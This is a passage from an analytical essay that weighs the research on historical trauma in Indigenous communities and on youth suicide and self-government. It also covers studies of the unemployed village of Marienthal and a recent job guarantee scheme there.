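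These examples come from a patient and from people at a workshop on historical grief, so they don't show how common such feelings are. The comparison with the Holocaust is also weaker than it seems. In *Are Children of Holocaust Survivors Less Well-Adapted?* (2003), Marinus van IJzendoorn and colleagues pooled 32 samples covering more than 4,000 people. They found signs of inherited trauma only in clinical samples, among people who were under stress for other reasons. Evidently even an atrocity on that scale does not always damage the next generation's mental health, so anyone who thinks the conquest of North America did has to explain what was different about it.

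### Ways the harm could travel

Boarding schools are the most straightforward explanation. By 1890, officials were threatening Native parents with jail or the loss of their rations if they kept their children at home. School staff beat children for speaking their own languages, and some abused them sexually. Children who spent years there saw little of normal parenting, and some later treated their own children as the staff had treated them. One workshop leader, who had never been to boarding school, described being neglected and sexually abused at home by parents who had. Harm of this kind can pass from parent to child even if the child knows nothing about the history.

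The United States also separated Native families by moving people from reservations to cities to find work, beginning in the 1950s. *The Impact of Historical Trauma on Health Outcomes for Indigenous Populations* (Gone, Hartmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a study by Melissa Walls and Les Whitbeck of 507 children aged 10 to 12 and their mothers. A family history of relocation was associated with alcohol problems in the grandparents, which predicted depression and delinquency in the grandchildren indirectly, through the mothers. But relocation was officially voluntary, so the families who left may already have been in difficulty.

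Parents might also harm their children by what they tell them about the past, or by telling them nothing. Poverty and discrimination can harm later generations without any psychological injury. The income gap of the former bison nations has lasted for generations, and it affects children regardless of what their parents tell them about the buffalo.

The biological explanation gets the most attention but has the least support. Epigenetic marks are chemical tags on DNA that change how active a gene is without changing the gene itself. Researchers usually measure one kind, called methylation. Rodriguez Espinosa (2022) writes, as is typical of the field, that scholars have linked historical trauma to such changes. The best-known human study, by Rachel Yehuda and colleagues (2016), took blood from 32 Holocaust survivors and 22 of their adult children, with comparison groups of only eight parents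 and nine children. At one site in a gene involved in the stress response, the survivors had more methylation than their comparison group and the children had less than theirs, so the children had not simply inherited their parents' mark.

Connie Mulligan and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study, using cheek swabs from 131 people in 48 Syrian families. They found differences at 14 DNA sites in people whose grandmothers had been pregnant during the violence of the early 1980s. But a female foetus already carries the cells that become her eggs, so the violence could have directly affected the cells these grandchildren came from. To show inheritance, researchers would have to follow a mark into a generation that had no exposure and rule out upbringing as its cause. Nobody has done this for a colonized people. *Association between gene methylation and experiences of historical trauma* compares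 methylation in Alaska Native people with their reported thoughts about loss, so it could show at most that the two are correlated.

### Asking people how often they think about loss

Most research on historical trauma uses a questionnaire, the Historical Loss Scale, which Whitbeck and colleagues published in 2004. They held discussions with elders on two reservations in the Midwest and listed the losses that came up. According to the record for the *Historical Loss Scale*, every item had come up at least twice, and everyone the researchers spoke with endorsed most of them, including the loss of land, language and culture. The finished scale has twelve items, such as "the loss of our land" and "loss of our people through early death". People rate how often they think of each loss, from never to several times a day. On a companion scale, they report how these thoughts affect them, with answers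 such as sadness, rage, shame and loss of sleep.

The first people to complete the Historical Loss Scale were 143 parents from reservations in the Midwest and reserves in Ontario. According to Native Health News' *Measuring the Burden of Historical Trauma*, about a third of them thought about the loss of their language every day, and almost a quarter thought daily about broken treaties. Whitbeck and colleagues (2009) then surveyed 459 children aged 11 to 13 and found that, although they were born after the old way of life had ended, they had daily thoughts of loss about as often as their mothers or other female caretakers did.

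But the loss the parents thought about most often was the damage done by alcohol, which came to mind every day for almost half of them. Someone whose brother is drinking himself to death will think about it daily, whatever they think about history. The same is true of early deaths, and of children who don't respect their elders. These items partly measure how much trouble a family is in now, so high scores should tend to go with drinking and depression.

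High scores may also be an effect of distress. Depressed people dwell on bad things, and a depressed Lakota woman may dwell on the history of her people. Her score would rise because she was depressed and might fall when she recovered, even though the history had not changed. On the other hand, a cheerful teacher of a dying language would think about its loss every working day. In a survey of 306 people on reservations in southern California, those who identified more strongly with an Indian way of life thought about loss more often but did not report more of the distress associated with it.

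Whitbeck and colleagues checked whether their scale was just another measure of depression, and found that thinking about loss and being depressed were related but separate. This doesn't show which causes the other. A better test is to follow people over time. *The Historical Loss Scale* (Armenta, Whitbeck and Habecker, 2016) used data on several hundred adolescents from seven reservations and reserves, who answered questions at four points between the ages of about 12 and 17. More frequent thoughts of loss were associated with increased anxiety. Armenta and colleagues saw no strong reason to expect anxiety to increase thoughts of loss, though they allowed for it in their analysis. Following people over time still doesn't rule out that something else, such as a death in the family, could bring on both.

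Results for alcohol and drugs are mixed. Among 452 parents and caretakers, scores on the emotional scale had a correlation of 0.18 with alcohol abuse, and so accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in it. How often they thought about loss had no direct correlation with alcohol abuse. Among 340 First Nations adults in Ontario, thoughts of loss did not predict marijuana use. Among 128 Native Hawaiian college students, thoughts of loss were associated with more substance use in those who perceived more discrimination, and with less in the others. Perhaps thinking about what Hawaiians had lost made some students decide to stay sober.

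### The children of residential-school pupils

Asking whether someone's parents went to a residential school avoids much of this difficulty. A woman's depression today may affect how she thinks about history, but not whether her mother attended a residential school fifty years ago. Canada is a better place to study this than the United States. The United States reformed its boarding schools in the 1930s, but Canada's continued unreformed into the 1970s, so many adults there have a parent who attended one.

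Amy Bombay, Kimberly Matheson and Hymie Anisman compared Indigenous adults who had at least one parent who attended the schools with Indigenous adults who had none. Both groups had ancestors who lost land and self-government, so any difference between them should mainly reflect the added effect of the schools. In the first study (2011), with 143 volunteers, the children of former pupils had more symptoms of depression, after controlling for age and income. They had also experienced more adversity in childhood and more trauma as adults, and they perceived more discrimination. These three stressors together statistically accounted for the link between a parent's schooling and depression.

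The same data fitted the opposite order about as well, with depression leading people to report more of the stressors. In the second study (2014), 399 people reacted to short stories about unpleasant encounters between groups. Those whose parents had attended were quicker to see discrimination and threat, and this was associated with depression, but again the researchers could not tell which came first. The studies make it fairly plausible that parents' schooling did harm, but they provide much less evidence about how that harm reached the children.

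In a third study, Matheson and colleagues (2017) examined what parents had told their children. Among 498 people, depression was highest in those whose parents had talked a great deal about their bad experiences at school. It was also raised, though less so, in those whose parents had kept silent. In a second group of 134 people, hearing about the schools from someone other than a parent was unrelated to depression. However, parents who tell their children too much may be doing worse themselves, and this alone could affect a child.

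Other studies looked at suicide, using much larger samples in Canada and one small sample in the United States. Gone and colleagues collected their results as odds ratios, which compare people with a family history of attendance to people without one.

| Study | People | Thoughts of suicide | Suicide attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elias and colleagues (2012) | 2,953 adults on or near reserves, Canada | 2.02 | 1.68 |
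| McQuaid and colleagues (2017) | 5,277 adults on or near reserves, Canada | 1.46 | 1.44 |
| Hackett and colleagues (2016) | 14,280 adults off reserve, Canada | Higher (ratio not given) | 2.00 |
| Brockie (2012) | 288 people aged 15–24 on or near a reservation, United States | No association | No association |

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. If 15 in 100 people without a family history had ever thought of suicide, the ratios in the third column would imply about 20 to 26 in 100 among people with that history. That is a large difference for something that happened to a relative, though most people in both groups would never have had such thoughts.

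The association does not appear everywhere. *Residential schools and the effects on Indigenous health and well-being in Canada*, a review of this research, includes a study of 11,362 Métis, a people of mixed Indigenous and European descent. In that study, a history of residential schooling had no significant link to thoughts of suicide. In the Elias study, the link appeared among participants who took a negative view of the schools. This partly brings back the earlier problem, since unhappy people may be more likely to blame the schools.

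Former pupils and their families also have mixed opinions of the schools. In the same study, only a third of former pupils who had suffered abuse at some point in their lives said that the school had affected them badly. In Tonya Brockie's American sample, 39 percent did not know whether anyone in their family had been to boarding school. Of those who had heard it discussed at home, slightly more thought the experience had been good than bad.

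Even the strong evidence is mostly about taking children from their parents and putting them in harsh institutions. It is much weaker evidence on whether the loss of a way of life would harm the grandchildren of people who raised their own children at home.

### What 32 studies add up to

Gone and colleagues searched the literature up to May 2017 and found, among 3,268 references, 32 reports that compared a measure of historical trauma with a measure of health in Indigenous people in the United States or Canada. Nineteen used a version of the Historical Loss Scale, eleven asked about relatives who had attended residential schools, and three used other approaches. (These add up to 33 because one dissertation is counted twice.) Most reports found that more historical trauma went with worse health.

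Gone and colleagues still decided they could draw no firm conclusion. The studies covered topics from smoking to binge eating, in groups that ranged from 10 parents to more than 14,000 adults. Researchers had changed the scale's wording, dropped items and scored the answers in different ways, so scores often could not be compared between studies. Some studies reported so many comparisons that a few were likely to be significant by chance.

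They also proposed better tests. Researchers could compare tribes that came under colonial rule in the seventeenth century with tribes that stayed free until the late nineteenth. Within one tribe, they could compare families that survived a massacre with families that were elsewhere. It may be most useful to study people who don't know what happened to their ancestors but whose family history can be found in records. If such people are worse off when their ancestors suffered more, the harm must have reached them without their thinking about it. If only people who know the history are worse off, how they interpret it now probably causes much of the harm. Researchers could start with a group like the young people in Brockie's sample who did not know their family's history.

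### Past injury and present injustice

In *Rethinking Historical Trauma* (2014), the psychiatrist Laurence Kirmayer, with Joseph Gone and Joshua Moses, argued that the persistent suffering of Indigenous peoples comes less from past trauma than from ongoing "structural violence", the harm that institutions do through the way they normally operate. In Canada's 2021 census, for example, Indigenous children were about 8 percent of children under 15 but more than half of those in foster care. A therapist who attributes a foster child's misery to what happened to her great-grandmother may be right, but the explanation directs attention to something nobody can change. It could also make the agency that took her from her mother look less responsible.

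This would help explain why the Holocaust comparison works badly. Many survivors' children grew up in countries where they had full political rights and could do well, while many Native children grew up poor under agencies that their parents did not control. If this explanation is right, the difference between the two groups is due as much to what happened after the atrocity as to the atrocity itself.

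The criticism is partly unfair to Brave Heart and DeBruyn, who wrote at the outset that racism and oppression continue to make things worse. It applies better to researchers who look for the injury inside individuals. In *American Indian Historical Trauma* (2019), Hartmann, Wendt and colleagues distinguish researchers who treat historical trauma as a clinical condition from those who treat it as one source of stress among others. They warn that both approaches can end up presenting Native identity itself as a risk factor, and they point out that the vast majority of American Indians today have no debilitating condition of this kind.

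Gone, who is Gros Ventre, made a different objection in *Reconsidering American Indian Historical Trauma* (2014). He discussed a story of war, capture and escape before the reservation, which an elderly Gros Ventre woman, Watches All, told an anthropologist at the start of the twentieth century. Gone used it to question whether we can assume, as a clinician today might, that such events traumatized people who lived with intertribal warfare and had their own ways of understanding it.

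One story can't show how captives usually fared, and Watches All may have left out feelings that had no place in a war story. But she told it to people who could still recognize what she had done. According to Lear, the Crow lost this kind of recognition on the reservation. If both are right, violence may do more lasting damage when people have also lost the standards they would have used to make sense of it, and a list of symptoms would not show the difference.

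### Why many people find the idea healing

Brave Heart has complained that others distort her theory, which she says is "not about staying stuck in the past". She meant it to start a process of healing. In her four-day programme, participants watch films about Wounded Knee and the boarding schools, draw a timeline of the traumatic events in their own lives and discuss it in small groups. They pray daily, take part in a purification ceremony, and finish with a Lakota ceremony for wiping the tears of mourners. One leader said afterwards that "until today, no one has ever wiped my tears". He had ridden for five winters in a memorial ride for the dead of 1890.

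The idea also gives people an explanation of their troubles that doesn't blame them. *Indigenous Historical Trauma*, an essay on the idea's appeal, links this to the Indian Health Service's underfunded and inadequate mental health care, and to a wish to talk about history instead of mental illness. A man who thinks he drinks because he is weak may be glad to learn that his family's drinking began when the government took his grandfather away to school.

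For this purpose, the theory may not need to be literally true. The Ojibwe historian Brenda Child, whom Gone and colleagues quote, says that Native people at the time had differing opinions of the boarding schools. She thinks the schools have since become a powerful metaphor for colonialism because they are easier to name than everything else that was done. The anthropologist James Waldram suggests that clinicians treat historical trauma as an "idiom of distress", a shared way of expressing suffering, rather than as a disorder. But a health department that must choose whether to pay for therapy or housing still needs to know what is causing the suffering.

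Evidence that the treatment works is limited. Brave Heart tested her programme in 1992 with 45 people, mostly Lakota service providers and community leaders. According to *Ke ala i ka Mauliola*, a study of young Native Hawaiians that summarizes the results, participants' grief decreased as they shared it with other Lakota, and they ended with more pride. The men generally gained less than the women. There was no comparison group, so any four days of prayer and good company might have had the same effect. *Mental Health Interventions That Address Historical Trauma among Indigenous Peoples*, a later review of such treatments in the United States, found only five studies, with 608 clients in all. The benefit was marginal, and in one study it did not last.

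## Community control and youth suicide

Canada took land and control of schooling from nearly all the First Nations of British Columbia (First Nations are the Indigenous peoples of Canada other than Inuit and Métis). Around 1990, some of these communities lost several young people to suicide while others lost none, and the trauma they shared can't explain that difference. In *Cultural Continuity as a Hedge Against Suicide in Canada’s First Nations* (1998), the psychologists Michael Chandler and Christopher Lalonde proposed that the difference depended on how strongly each community stayed connected to its own past and future. They called this connection cultural continuity and measured it mostly by whether a community ran its own affairs. Their study is the best-known evidence that self-government protects people after the loss of a way of life.

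### Being the same person over time

Passing thoughts of suicide are common, so Chandler and Lalonde ask why most people who have them choose to live. They answer that people look after their future because they expect it to be theirs. This requires some way of seeing oneself as the same person despite change, and teenagers change a great deal.

In earlier research, Chandler and Lalonde and their colleagues asked more than 200 young people to explain how someone stays the same person over time. They asked about the young people's own lives and about fictional characters who change, such as Scrooge in *A Christmas Carol*. Younger children pointed to a name or fingerprints. Older teenagers talked about a person's underlying character, or explained how the past had caused the present. Everyone had some answer, but a teenager may reject a childish answer before finding a better one. Chandler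 and Lalonde think ordinary troubles are more dangerous during that time, which would explain why suicidal behaviour peaks in youth and usually passes.

Chandler and Lalonde tested the idea on young patients in a psychiatric hospital. *Cultural Continuity as a Moderator of Suicide Risk among Canada's First Nations* reports that patients who were not suicidal gave immature answers but always had one. All but two of the suicidal patients, or 85 percent, tried to find an answer and failed, and greater depression did not account for this. If two patients were the other 15 percent, the group had only about 13 people, although the 1998 paper gives almost the same percentage for about 50 suicidal adolescents. A more serious problem is that the patients were already suicidal when they were interviewed. Someone who has given up on the future may struggle to explain how she is connected to it, so the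 failure may be a result of being suicidal rather than a cause.

A girl who is unsure who she is becoming can still rely on belonging to a people with obligations to its past and plans for its future. If her community has lost those obligations and plans, she has less to rely on. Ed Connors, who works with a life-promotion programme in Ontario, takes a similar view. In Wise Practices' *Strengthening Indigenous Identity*, he says the spirit is most vulnerable at the transitions between stages of life, which is why his people created ceremonies for them. Lear would probably agree with much of this, but Chandler and Lalonde's version makes a prediction that researchers can check against death records.

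### What the bands controlled

The coroner's office in British Columbia recorded 97 suicides by Native people aged 15 to 24 between 1987 and 1992, a yearly rate of 108 per 100,000, compared with 24 for all young people in the province. Chandler and Lalonde assigned each death to one of 196 bands, the local communities through which the Canadian government deals with First Nations. They had to rely mostly on existing government records, and settled on six markers of cultural continuity.

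| Marker | How a band qualified | Share of Native youth in such bands | Youth suicide rate with the marker | Rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-government | Won a large measure of legal, economic and political independence | 12.3% | 18.2 | 121.0 |
| Land claims | Began early to seek title to its traditional land | 64.3% | 86.8 | 147.3 |
| Education | Most pupils attended a school run by the band | 21.8% | 71.1 | 116.2 |
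| Health services | Had some direct control, such as funding for permanent staff | 46.4% | 89.0 | 125.1 |
| Cultural facilities | Had at least one building set aside for cultural use | 61.7% | 99.4 | 128.7 |
| Police and fire services | Had substantial control of both | 62.1% | 99.0 | 123.7 |

In bands with none of the six markers, the youth suicide rate was 137.5 deaths per 100,000 young people a year. The rate tended to fall as the number of markers rose, and bands with all six had no youth suicides.

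In their later study, Chandler and Lalonde extended the data to cover 1993 to 2000 and added two markers. One was whether women held most of the seats on the band council, which was included because many coastal First Nations trace descent through the mother. The other was local control of child and family services. Aboriginal leaders had asked for this marker because agencies had taken large numbers of children from their families in the 1960s. Suicide rates were lower wherever any one of the eight markers was present, and zero where all eight were present.

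Some accounts exaggerate these results. Wise Practices quotes a 2006 article by Chandler and Travis Proulx, which puts the youth suicide rate in communities without the markers at more than 100 times the national average. In the original study, these communities had a rate of 137.5, less than six times the rate for all young people in the province.

### One death among sixty young people

Most bands are so small that a single death can greatly change their youth suicide rate. Following a band with 60 young people for five years gives 300 person-years. If none of them dies by suicide, the rate is zero, and if one does, it is 333 per 100,000 a year, about fourteen times the provincial rate for young people.

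Suppose the true risk in this band is 100 per 100,000 a year, close to the average for Native youth in the province at the time. We would expect 0.3 deaths in five years, and the chance of none is e^(−0.3), or 74 percent. Among a hundred identical bands, about 74 would record no suicides and the rest would appear to be in crisis, despite having the same risk. The highest rate for any band in the 1998 study was 3,636 per 100,000, equivalent to two deaths among eleven young people in five years.

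Chandler and Lalonde emphasize that 111 of the 196 bands had no youth suicides, but this is not evidence that some communities were safer than others. The bands had an average of 91 young people each. If they had all been that size and faced the same risk, about 119 would have had no youth suicides by chance alone. Differences in size would make that number higher.

The later chapter's claim that over 90 percent of these suicides occurred in fewer than 10 percent of the bands would be much better evidence, but it contradicts the earlier figures. If 111 bands had no deaths, the other 85 had at least one each. With only 97 deaths in total, most of those 85 must have had exactly one.

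Chandler and Lalonde also report that the communities with suicides in 1993–2000 were mostly the same as in the earlier period, as were those without. Luck would not produce this consistency, but differences in community size would, because a band with 20 young people will probably have no deaths in either period and a band with 500 will probably have some in both. Their finding that more than half the bands had no suicides over all 14 years is harder to attribute to luck, though many of those bands were presumably tiny. They concede that some communities without suicides may be "just those whose luck has not yet run out".

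Pooling the bands solves part of this problem. The self-governing bands together had 2,201 young people, and their rate of 18.2 corresponds to two suicides. At the other bands' rate, there would have been about 13. If each death were independent of the others, the chance of seeing two or fewer would be less than one in 5,000. But suicides often cluster, because a death raises the risk for friends and relatives. If they came in groups of four, we would expect only about three groups, and the chance of having none would be about 4 percent. The difference is probably still real, but it is much less certain than it would be if the deaths were independent.

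Pooling helps less with the most famous result, that bands with all six markers had no youth suicides. These were some of the self-governing bands, so together they had fewer than 2,201 young people. If they had 300, there would still be a 20 percent chance of no suicides in five years at the average Native rate. Pooling also does not remove other differences between bands. Only a few were self-governing, and anything else they had in common could explain why their youth suicide rate was lower.

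### Money, distance and which came first

Poverty did not explain much of the difference in suicide rates between bands, though it was an obvious candidate given how much the casino payments helped Cherokee children. Chandler and Lalonde combined six rough measures of each band's circumstances, including unemployment, education and crowding, into an index. Its correlation with suicide was only 0.11, which was not statistically significant. Remoteness was no better an explanation. In 1998 they had found the lowest rate, 78, in remote communities and the highest, 147, in those classed as urban, but in the later data the differences were not significant.

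I don't think this rules out poverty as a cause. Chandler and Lalonde compared wealth with the suicide rates of individual bands, where one death can raise the rate from zero to several hundred per 100,000. That much noise would hide even a fairly strong relationship. They tested the cultural markers by pooling bands into large groups, which greatly reduces the noise, so a fair comparison would pool the richest and poorest bands in the same way. They don't seem to think money is irrelevant, because they call wholesale economic reform "almost guaranteed to work" against suicide, although politically unlikely.

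Statistics Canada later got a quite different result by following individuals instead of bands. Mohan Kumar and Michael Tjepkema (2019) linked answers from a 2011 survey to deaths up to 2016. First Nations people died by suicide at about three times the rate of non-Indigenous people. Income, employment, education, marital status and where people lived statistically accounted for 78 percent of the excess. For Inuit, whose rate was about nine times that of non-Indigenous people, the same factors accounted for 40 percent. These figures make it hard to believe that material conditions matter as little as the correlation of 0.11 suggests. They don't show that community control is unimportant, because having a job or finishing school may itself depend on whether a community runs its own school and clinic.

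The index of wealth also left out some conditions that matter a great deal on a reserve, such as long-term warnings that a community's tap water is unsafe. *Is Suicide a Water Justice Issue?*, an exploratory study, looks at these warnings. A band without safe water may well also lack the money and staff to run its own clinic.

Causation might also run in the opposite direction. A community in which fewer people are grieving or drinking has more energy to negotiate with the government, and officials may be more willing to hand services to communities that seem to be coping. Chandler and Lalonde worried about this with child services, so they also counted children in care. The proportion was 1.4 percent in bands that had suicides and 1.1 percent in bands that had none. That difference is consistent with their theory, but also with the simpler explanation that some communities had fewer troubled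 families to begin with. In 1998 they had already acknowledged that an unknown third factor might produce both community action and low suicide rates.

The two studies compare different bands over the same years. A better test would compare each band before and after it took over a school or a health service. If suicides fell only afterwards, neither long-standing wealth nor good organization could easily explain the drop.

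### Culture or power

Most of the six markers don't obviously measure culture. Chandler and Lalonde judged control of fire services largely by whether the band owned firefighting equipment, which does little to give a teenager a sense of identity. *Inuktut Vitality as a Protective Factor of Suicide Risk among Nunavut Inuit* (Loggie, 2025) reports that critics, including Darcy Hallett, have suggested "local control" as a better name for what the markers measure. Oster and colleagues similarly suspect that the markers partly measure administrative autonomy or self-determination (*Cultural continuity, traditional Indigenous language, and diabetes in Alberta First Nations*, 2014).

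This criticism makes the study more relevant to self-government, because it suggests that power over local institutions is what helps. But the data can't isolate the effect of self-government, because every self-governing band also had other markers, and all but two had at least five of them.

Language is a more clearly cultural marker, and a community can keep its language with little political power. Hallett, Chandler and Lalonde (2007) used census answers to identify bands where more than half the members could hold a conversation in an Aboriginal language. According to Loggie, there was one youth suicide in the 16 bands above this threshold and 84 in the 136 below it, or yearly rates of 13 and 97 per 100,000. At the higher rate, the 16 bands would have had about seven deaths. Among bands with the same number of the original markers, those that kept their language also had lower rates,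 which suggests that culture might help in addition to control.

One more death would have doubled the rate in the 16 bands. Languages also tend to survive where outsiders came late or in small numbers, so bands that kept theirs may have suffered less disruption of every kind. In Alberta, Oster and colleagues found less diabetes in First Nations where more people knew their language, even after adjusting for economic conditions. It seems more likely that language goes with many other things that keep people healthy, such as hunting or close families, than that Chandler and Lalonde's theory explains this result, though people who care for their future selves might eat better.

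Evidence from Australia is mixed. Gibson and colleagues (2021) studied suicides among Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people aged 15 to 24 in Queensland between 2001 and 2015. Suicide rates were lower in areas where more people took part in cultural events and community organizations, and higher where more people reported discrimination. Participation is a more direct measure of culture than whether a community owns a fire engine. *Protective Factors against Self-Harm and Suicidality among Australian Indigenous Adolescents*, a national study that followed individual children, found that those who valued their cultural identity, according to their parents, were not at lower risk, which surprised the researchers. Parents may misjudge what teenagers care about, or living among people who keep up a culture may help a young person more than valuing it privately, as Chandler and Lalonde's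 theory would suggest.

### Greenland and Nunavut

The Arctic is a harder test for this theory, because Inuit kept their language and later gained a good deal of political control. In the 1950s and 1960s, the Canadian government pressed Inuit to move from hunting camps into permanent settlements and sent many of their children to English-language schools. Loggie writes that suicide was rare among Inuit before the 1970s. The rate began to rise in the late 1960s and climbed sharply in the 1980s and 1990s, especially among the young. According to *Protective Factors in the Inuit Population of Nunavut*, the rate for Inuit in Nunavut was 99 per 100,000 in 2011, compared with 11 for Canada as a whole, and it reached 127 in 2013.

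Greenland went through a similar change somewhat earlier. Denmark began rapidly modernizing it around 1950 and moved much of the population from small settlements into towns. Peter Bjerregaard and Inge Lynge, in *Suicide: A Challenge in Modern Greenland* (2006), report that the later rise in suicide occurred mostly among people born after 1950. Bjerregaard and Christina Larsen (2015) found that the suicide rate rose steeply between 1960 and 1980, then stayed around 100 per 100,000 for three decades.

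Suicide rose mainly among the children of the adults who had moved from camps to settlements. These children had never been full members of the old way of life, so the rise is strong evidence that the transitional generation is not the only one to suffer. Loggie cites the anthropologist Michael Kral, who argues that these young people were cut off from both the old and the new ways of making sense of life. Their parents could at least remember being good hunters. The harm did not end with those children, since a teenager in Nunavut in 2013 was born in the 1990s, often to parents who had grown up in a settlement.

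The children also grew up with problems their grandparents hadn't had, so the long delay doesn't show that lost meaning was the cause. Bjerregaard and Lynge found that suicidal thoughts in Greenland were more common in people who had grown up in homes with alcohol problems or violence. Parents who could not cope with the change may have passed the harm on to their children in this way.

The view that community control protects people from suicide also fits poorly with the evidence from Greenland and Nunavut. Greenland gained home rule in 1979 and wider self-government in 2009. Nearly everyone there speaks Greenlandic, and its people run their own schools and hospitals, so it would score well on most of Chandler and Lalonde's markers. Everyone aged 15 to 24 in 2009 had been born under home rule, but the suicide rate was still several times higher than in Denmark. Nunavut became a territory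 with a mostly Inuit electorate in 1999, and its suicide rate has also remained very high.

The suicide rate in Greenland stopped rising at about the time home rule began. Home rule may have helped, but we can't tell from one country and one date whether the timing was a coincidence. Formal control may also have come without much change in how institutions worked. Loggie points out that students in Nunavut still have to pass an English exam written for Alberta, and that English remains the main language of government and the upper grades.

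Loggie tested whether language made a difference within Nunavut by comparing changes in 25 communities over about fifteen years. Of five measures of language use, only the share of Inuit using Inuktut, the Inuit language, as their main language at home was significantly related to suicide. Suicide rates tended to fall where this share grew and rise where it shrank, even after adjusting for income, schooling and unemployment. This is a better design than comparing different places at one time, but the communities are small enough for the sixty-person problem to apply. The pattern also does not hold for the territory as a whole. On average, the share fell from 71 to 64 percent, while the mean suicide rate fell from 98 to 85.

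Bjerregaard and Larsen found that suicide in Nuuk, Greenland's capital, peaked early and then declined, while it kept rising in the east and north. Nuuk has the parliament and most of the good jobs. East Greenlanders speak a distinct form of the language and live far from the politicians who make decisions about their schools and clinics, so a government in Nuuk may feel almost as distant to them as one in Copenhagen. This would fit the findings from British Columbia, where the self-governing communities were small enough for a teenager to know the people in charge. But poverty could explain the regional difference just as well, because the east is also one of the poorest parts of the country.

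## Towns that lost their industry

Inuit in Greenland and Nunavut lost a livelihood while officials from elsewhere ran their schools and settlements, so it is hard to tell whether the lost livelihood or the outside control did the damage. A town that loses its factory is a simpler comparison, because its people keep the vote and, in most rich countries, get some income while they are out of work. They lose their jobs, the standing that came with them, and often many of the town's shared evening activities. If they then stop planning for the future or die young, poverty may still be the reason, because unemployment pay is nearly always lower than a wage.

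### Marienthal after the mill closed

*Marienthal* (1933), by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, is the classic study of such a place. Marienthal was an Austrian village of about 1,500 people, some twenty miles from Vienna, with one large textile factory, which closed in 1929. Lazarsfeld reported in *An unemployed village* (1932) that only eighty villagers had work about two years later. Most of the other families lived on unemployment relief, which shrank over time and eventually ran out. Their incomes averaged about a quarter of normal wages.

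To avoid arriving as investigators, the researchers handed out donated clothes, ran a sewing class and held medical consultations, taking notes as they did so. Migrant Knowledge (2020) reports that the results included records on 478 families and detailed life histories of 62 people. The researchers also counted many things, and people still read the study mainly for these counts.

Villagers had much more time to read, but they borrowed 49 percent fewer library books in 1931 than in 1929, even though the library had stopped charging for loans and had recently acquired another village's collection. Subscriptions to the Social Democrats' serious newspaper fell by 60 percent between 1927 and 1930, while the party's lighter paper lost only 27 percent. The unemployed could get the serious paper for less than half the price of the lighter one. Political and social clubs cut their fees to almost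 nothing and still lost between a third and nearly two thirds of their members. The cremation society gained members because it spared families the cost of a funeral.

Time seemed to slow down, at least for the men. From a hidden window, the researchers watched a hundred people walk along the main street around noon. Of the 68 men, 46 stopped at least twice, but only 5 of the 32 women did. Among people who walked without stopping, the men averaged about 2.3 miles an hour and the women about 2.7. Of a hundred men, 88 were not wearing a watch. When the researchers asked men to write down what they did each hour, the men wrote entries such as "In the meantime midday comes around". A man might record waking his children as the activity for a whole hour.

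This difference between men and women is some of the best evidence in the study. A husband and wife were equally poor, so poverty alone can't explain why he dawdled and she hurried. She still had meals to cook and clothes to mend, while he had almost nothing he had to do by a set time. But being busy was not enough for the women either. They had less work than when they had both a home to run and a factory shift, yet nearly all of them wanted to go back to the factory. One said she wanted to return not only for the money, but because alone between four walls "one isn't really alive".

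To measure hope, the researchers read what schoolchildren had written about Christmas. The presents that Marienthal children wanted would have cost 12 schillings on average, compared with 36 for children from nearby villages, and almost a third of the Marienthal essays began with something like "If my parents weren't out of work". Of 57 adults who told their life stories, 15 had plans, and only one of those had acted on them. The researchers also offered a pair of trousers for the best essay by an older child or young adult on how they saw their future. Only 15 people entered. A seventeen-year-old tailor's apprentice set out the steps he would take to become a cutter and then a master tailor. The entrants without apprenticeships wrote about socialism or world revolution, but not about their own plans.

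The apprentice in the essays had a standard for doing well and a way to reach it. Lear says the Crow lost both. The unemployed weavers of Marienthal still had the standard, since mills were running elsewhere and everyone in the town knew what a good weaver was. They had lost only the chance to be one, yet many of them gave up on the future. So people can become listless even when their community's ideas of a good life survive.

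The researchers sorted the village's families by attitude. They judged about 23 percent to be "unbroken", meaning that they still made plans and looked for work. Another 70 percent were "resigned". These families kept their homes orderly and looked after their children well, but had no expectations. The remaining 7 percent were "broken", either in despair or too apathetic to look after the home. Resigned people were not always miserable. On one December evening at the Workers' Club, the men told each other tall stories about poaching and ghosts.

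Attitudes followed income closely. In Lazarsfeld's early figures, unbroken families had an average of 34 schillings a month, adjusted for family size, while resigned families had 30 and broken ones 23. This may be partly because hopeful people found more odd jobs. Still, the differences in income were small compared with the differences in outlook, and Lazarsfeld expected more families to collapse as relief payments shrank. The study also had no comparison town, and nobody had timed the men's walking before the factory closed. Sixty people had emigrated, most of them under forty, so the researchers described those who had stayed.

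The villagers of Marienthal kept their political rights, but these did little for them, since voting gave them no way to reopen the mill. Turnout was 92 percent in both 1929 and 1932, but voting was compulsory, and the parties' shares hardly changed. Party members stopped arguing with each other, and some people began informing on their neighbours, though many socialists of the time had expected mass unemployment to make workers rebel. Reports of people working while on relief rose from 9 in 1928–29 to 28 in 1930–31, and nearly all the additional reports were false.

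### A guaranteed job in the same place

Jahoda went back to Marienthal late in 1933. She opposed the authoritarian government that had taken power but supported its work scheme for the unemployed, because she thought only work of some kind could counter their resignation. Much later she listed what she thought a job provides besides pay: a structure for the day, regular activity, contact with people outside the family, a share in a common purpose, and a recognized place in society.

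In October 2020 the Austrian employment service began to test this idea in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. It offered a job to every resident who had been out of work for nine months or more. *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2025) evaluates the scheme. Some people got subsidized jobs with ordinary employers, but most worked for a new social enterprise that did carpentry, tailoring, gardening and renovation. The organizers fitted jobs to people's health, skills and other obligations. A sixty-year-old man who had applied for more than 600 jobs in three years catalogued the history of Marienthal for the local museum. Participants could refuse a job without losing their benefits, but no one who received an offer after the training refused it.

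Kasy and Lehner paired the first 62 participants by age, education and work history. One person in each pair, chosen at random, started work in December 2020 and the other the following April. When the researchers surveyed both groups in February 2021, those in work scored 0.68 out of 1 on an index of the benefits Jahoda had described, against 0.57 for those still waiting. They also scored higher on well-being, 0.73 against 0.58. Work had no clear effect on depression, anxiety or physical health. A later comparison with unemployed people in similar towns suggests the gains on the index lasted into 2022, though only about a third of the people in those towns answered the survey.

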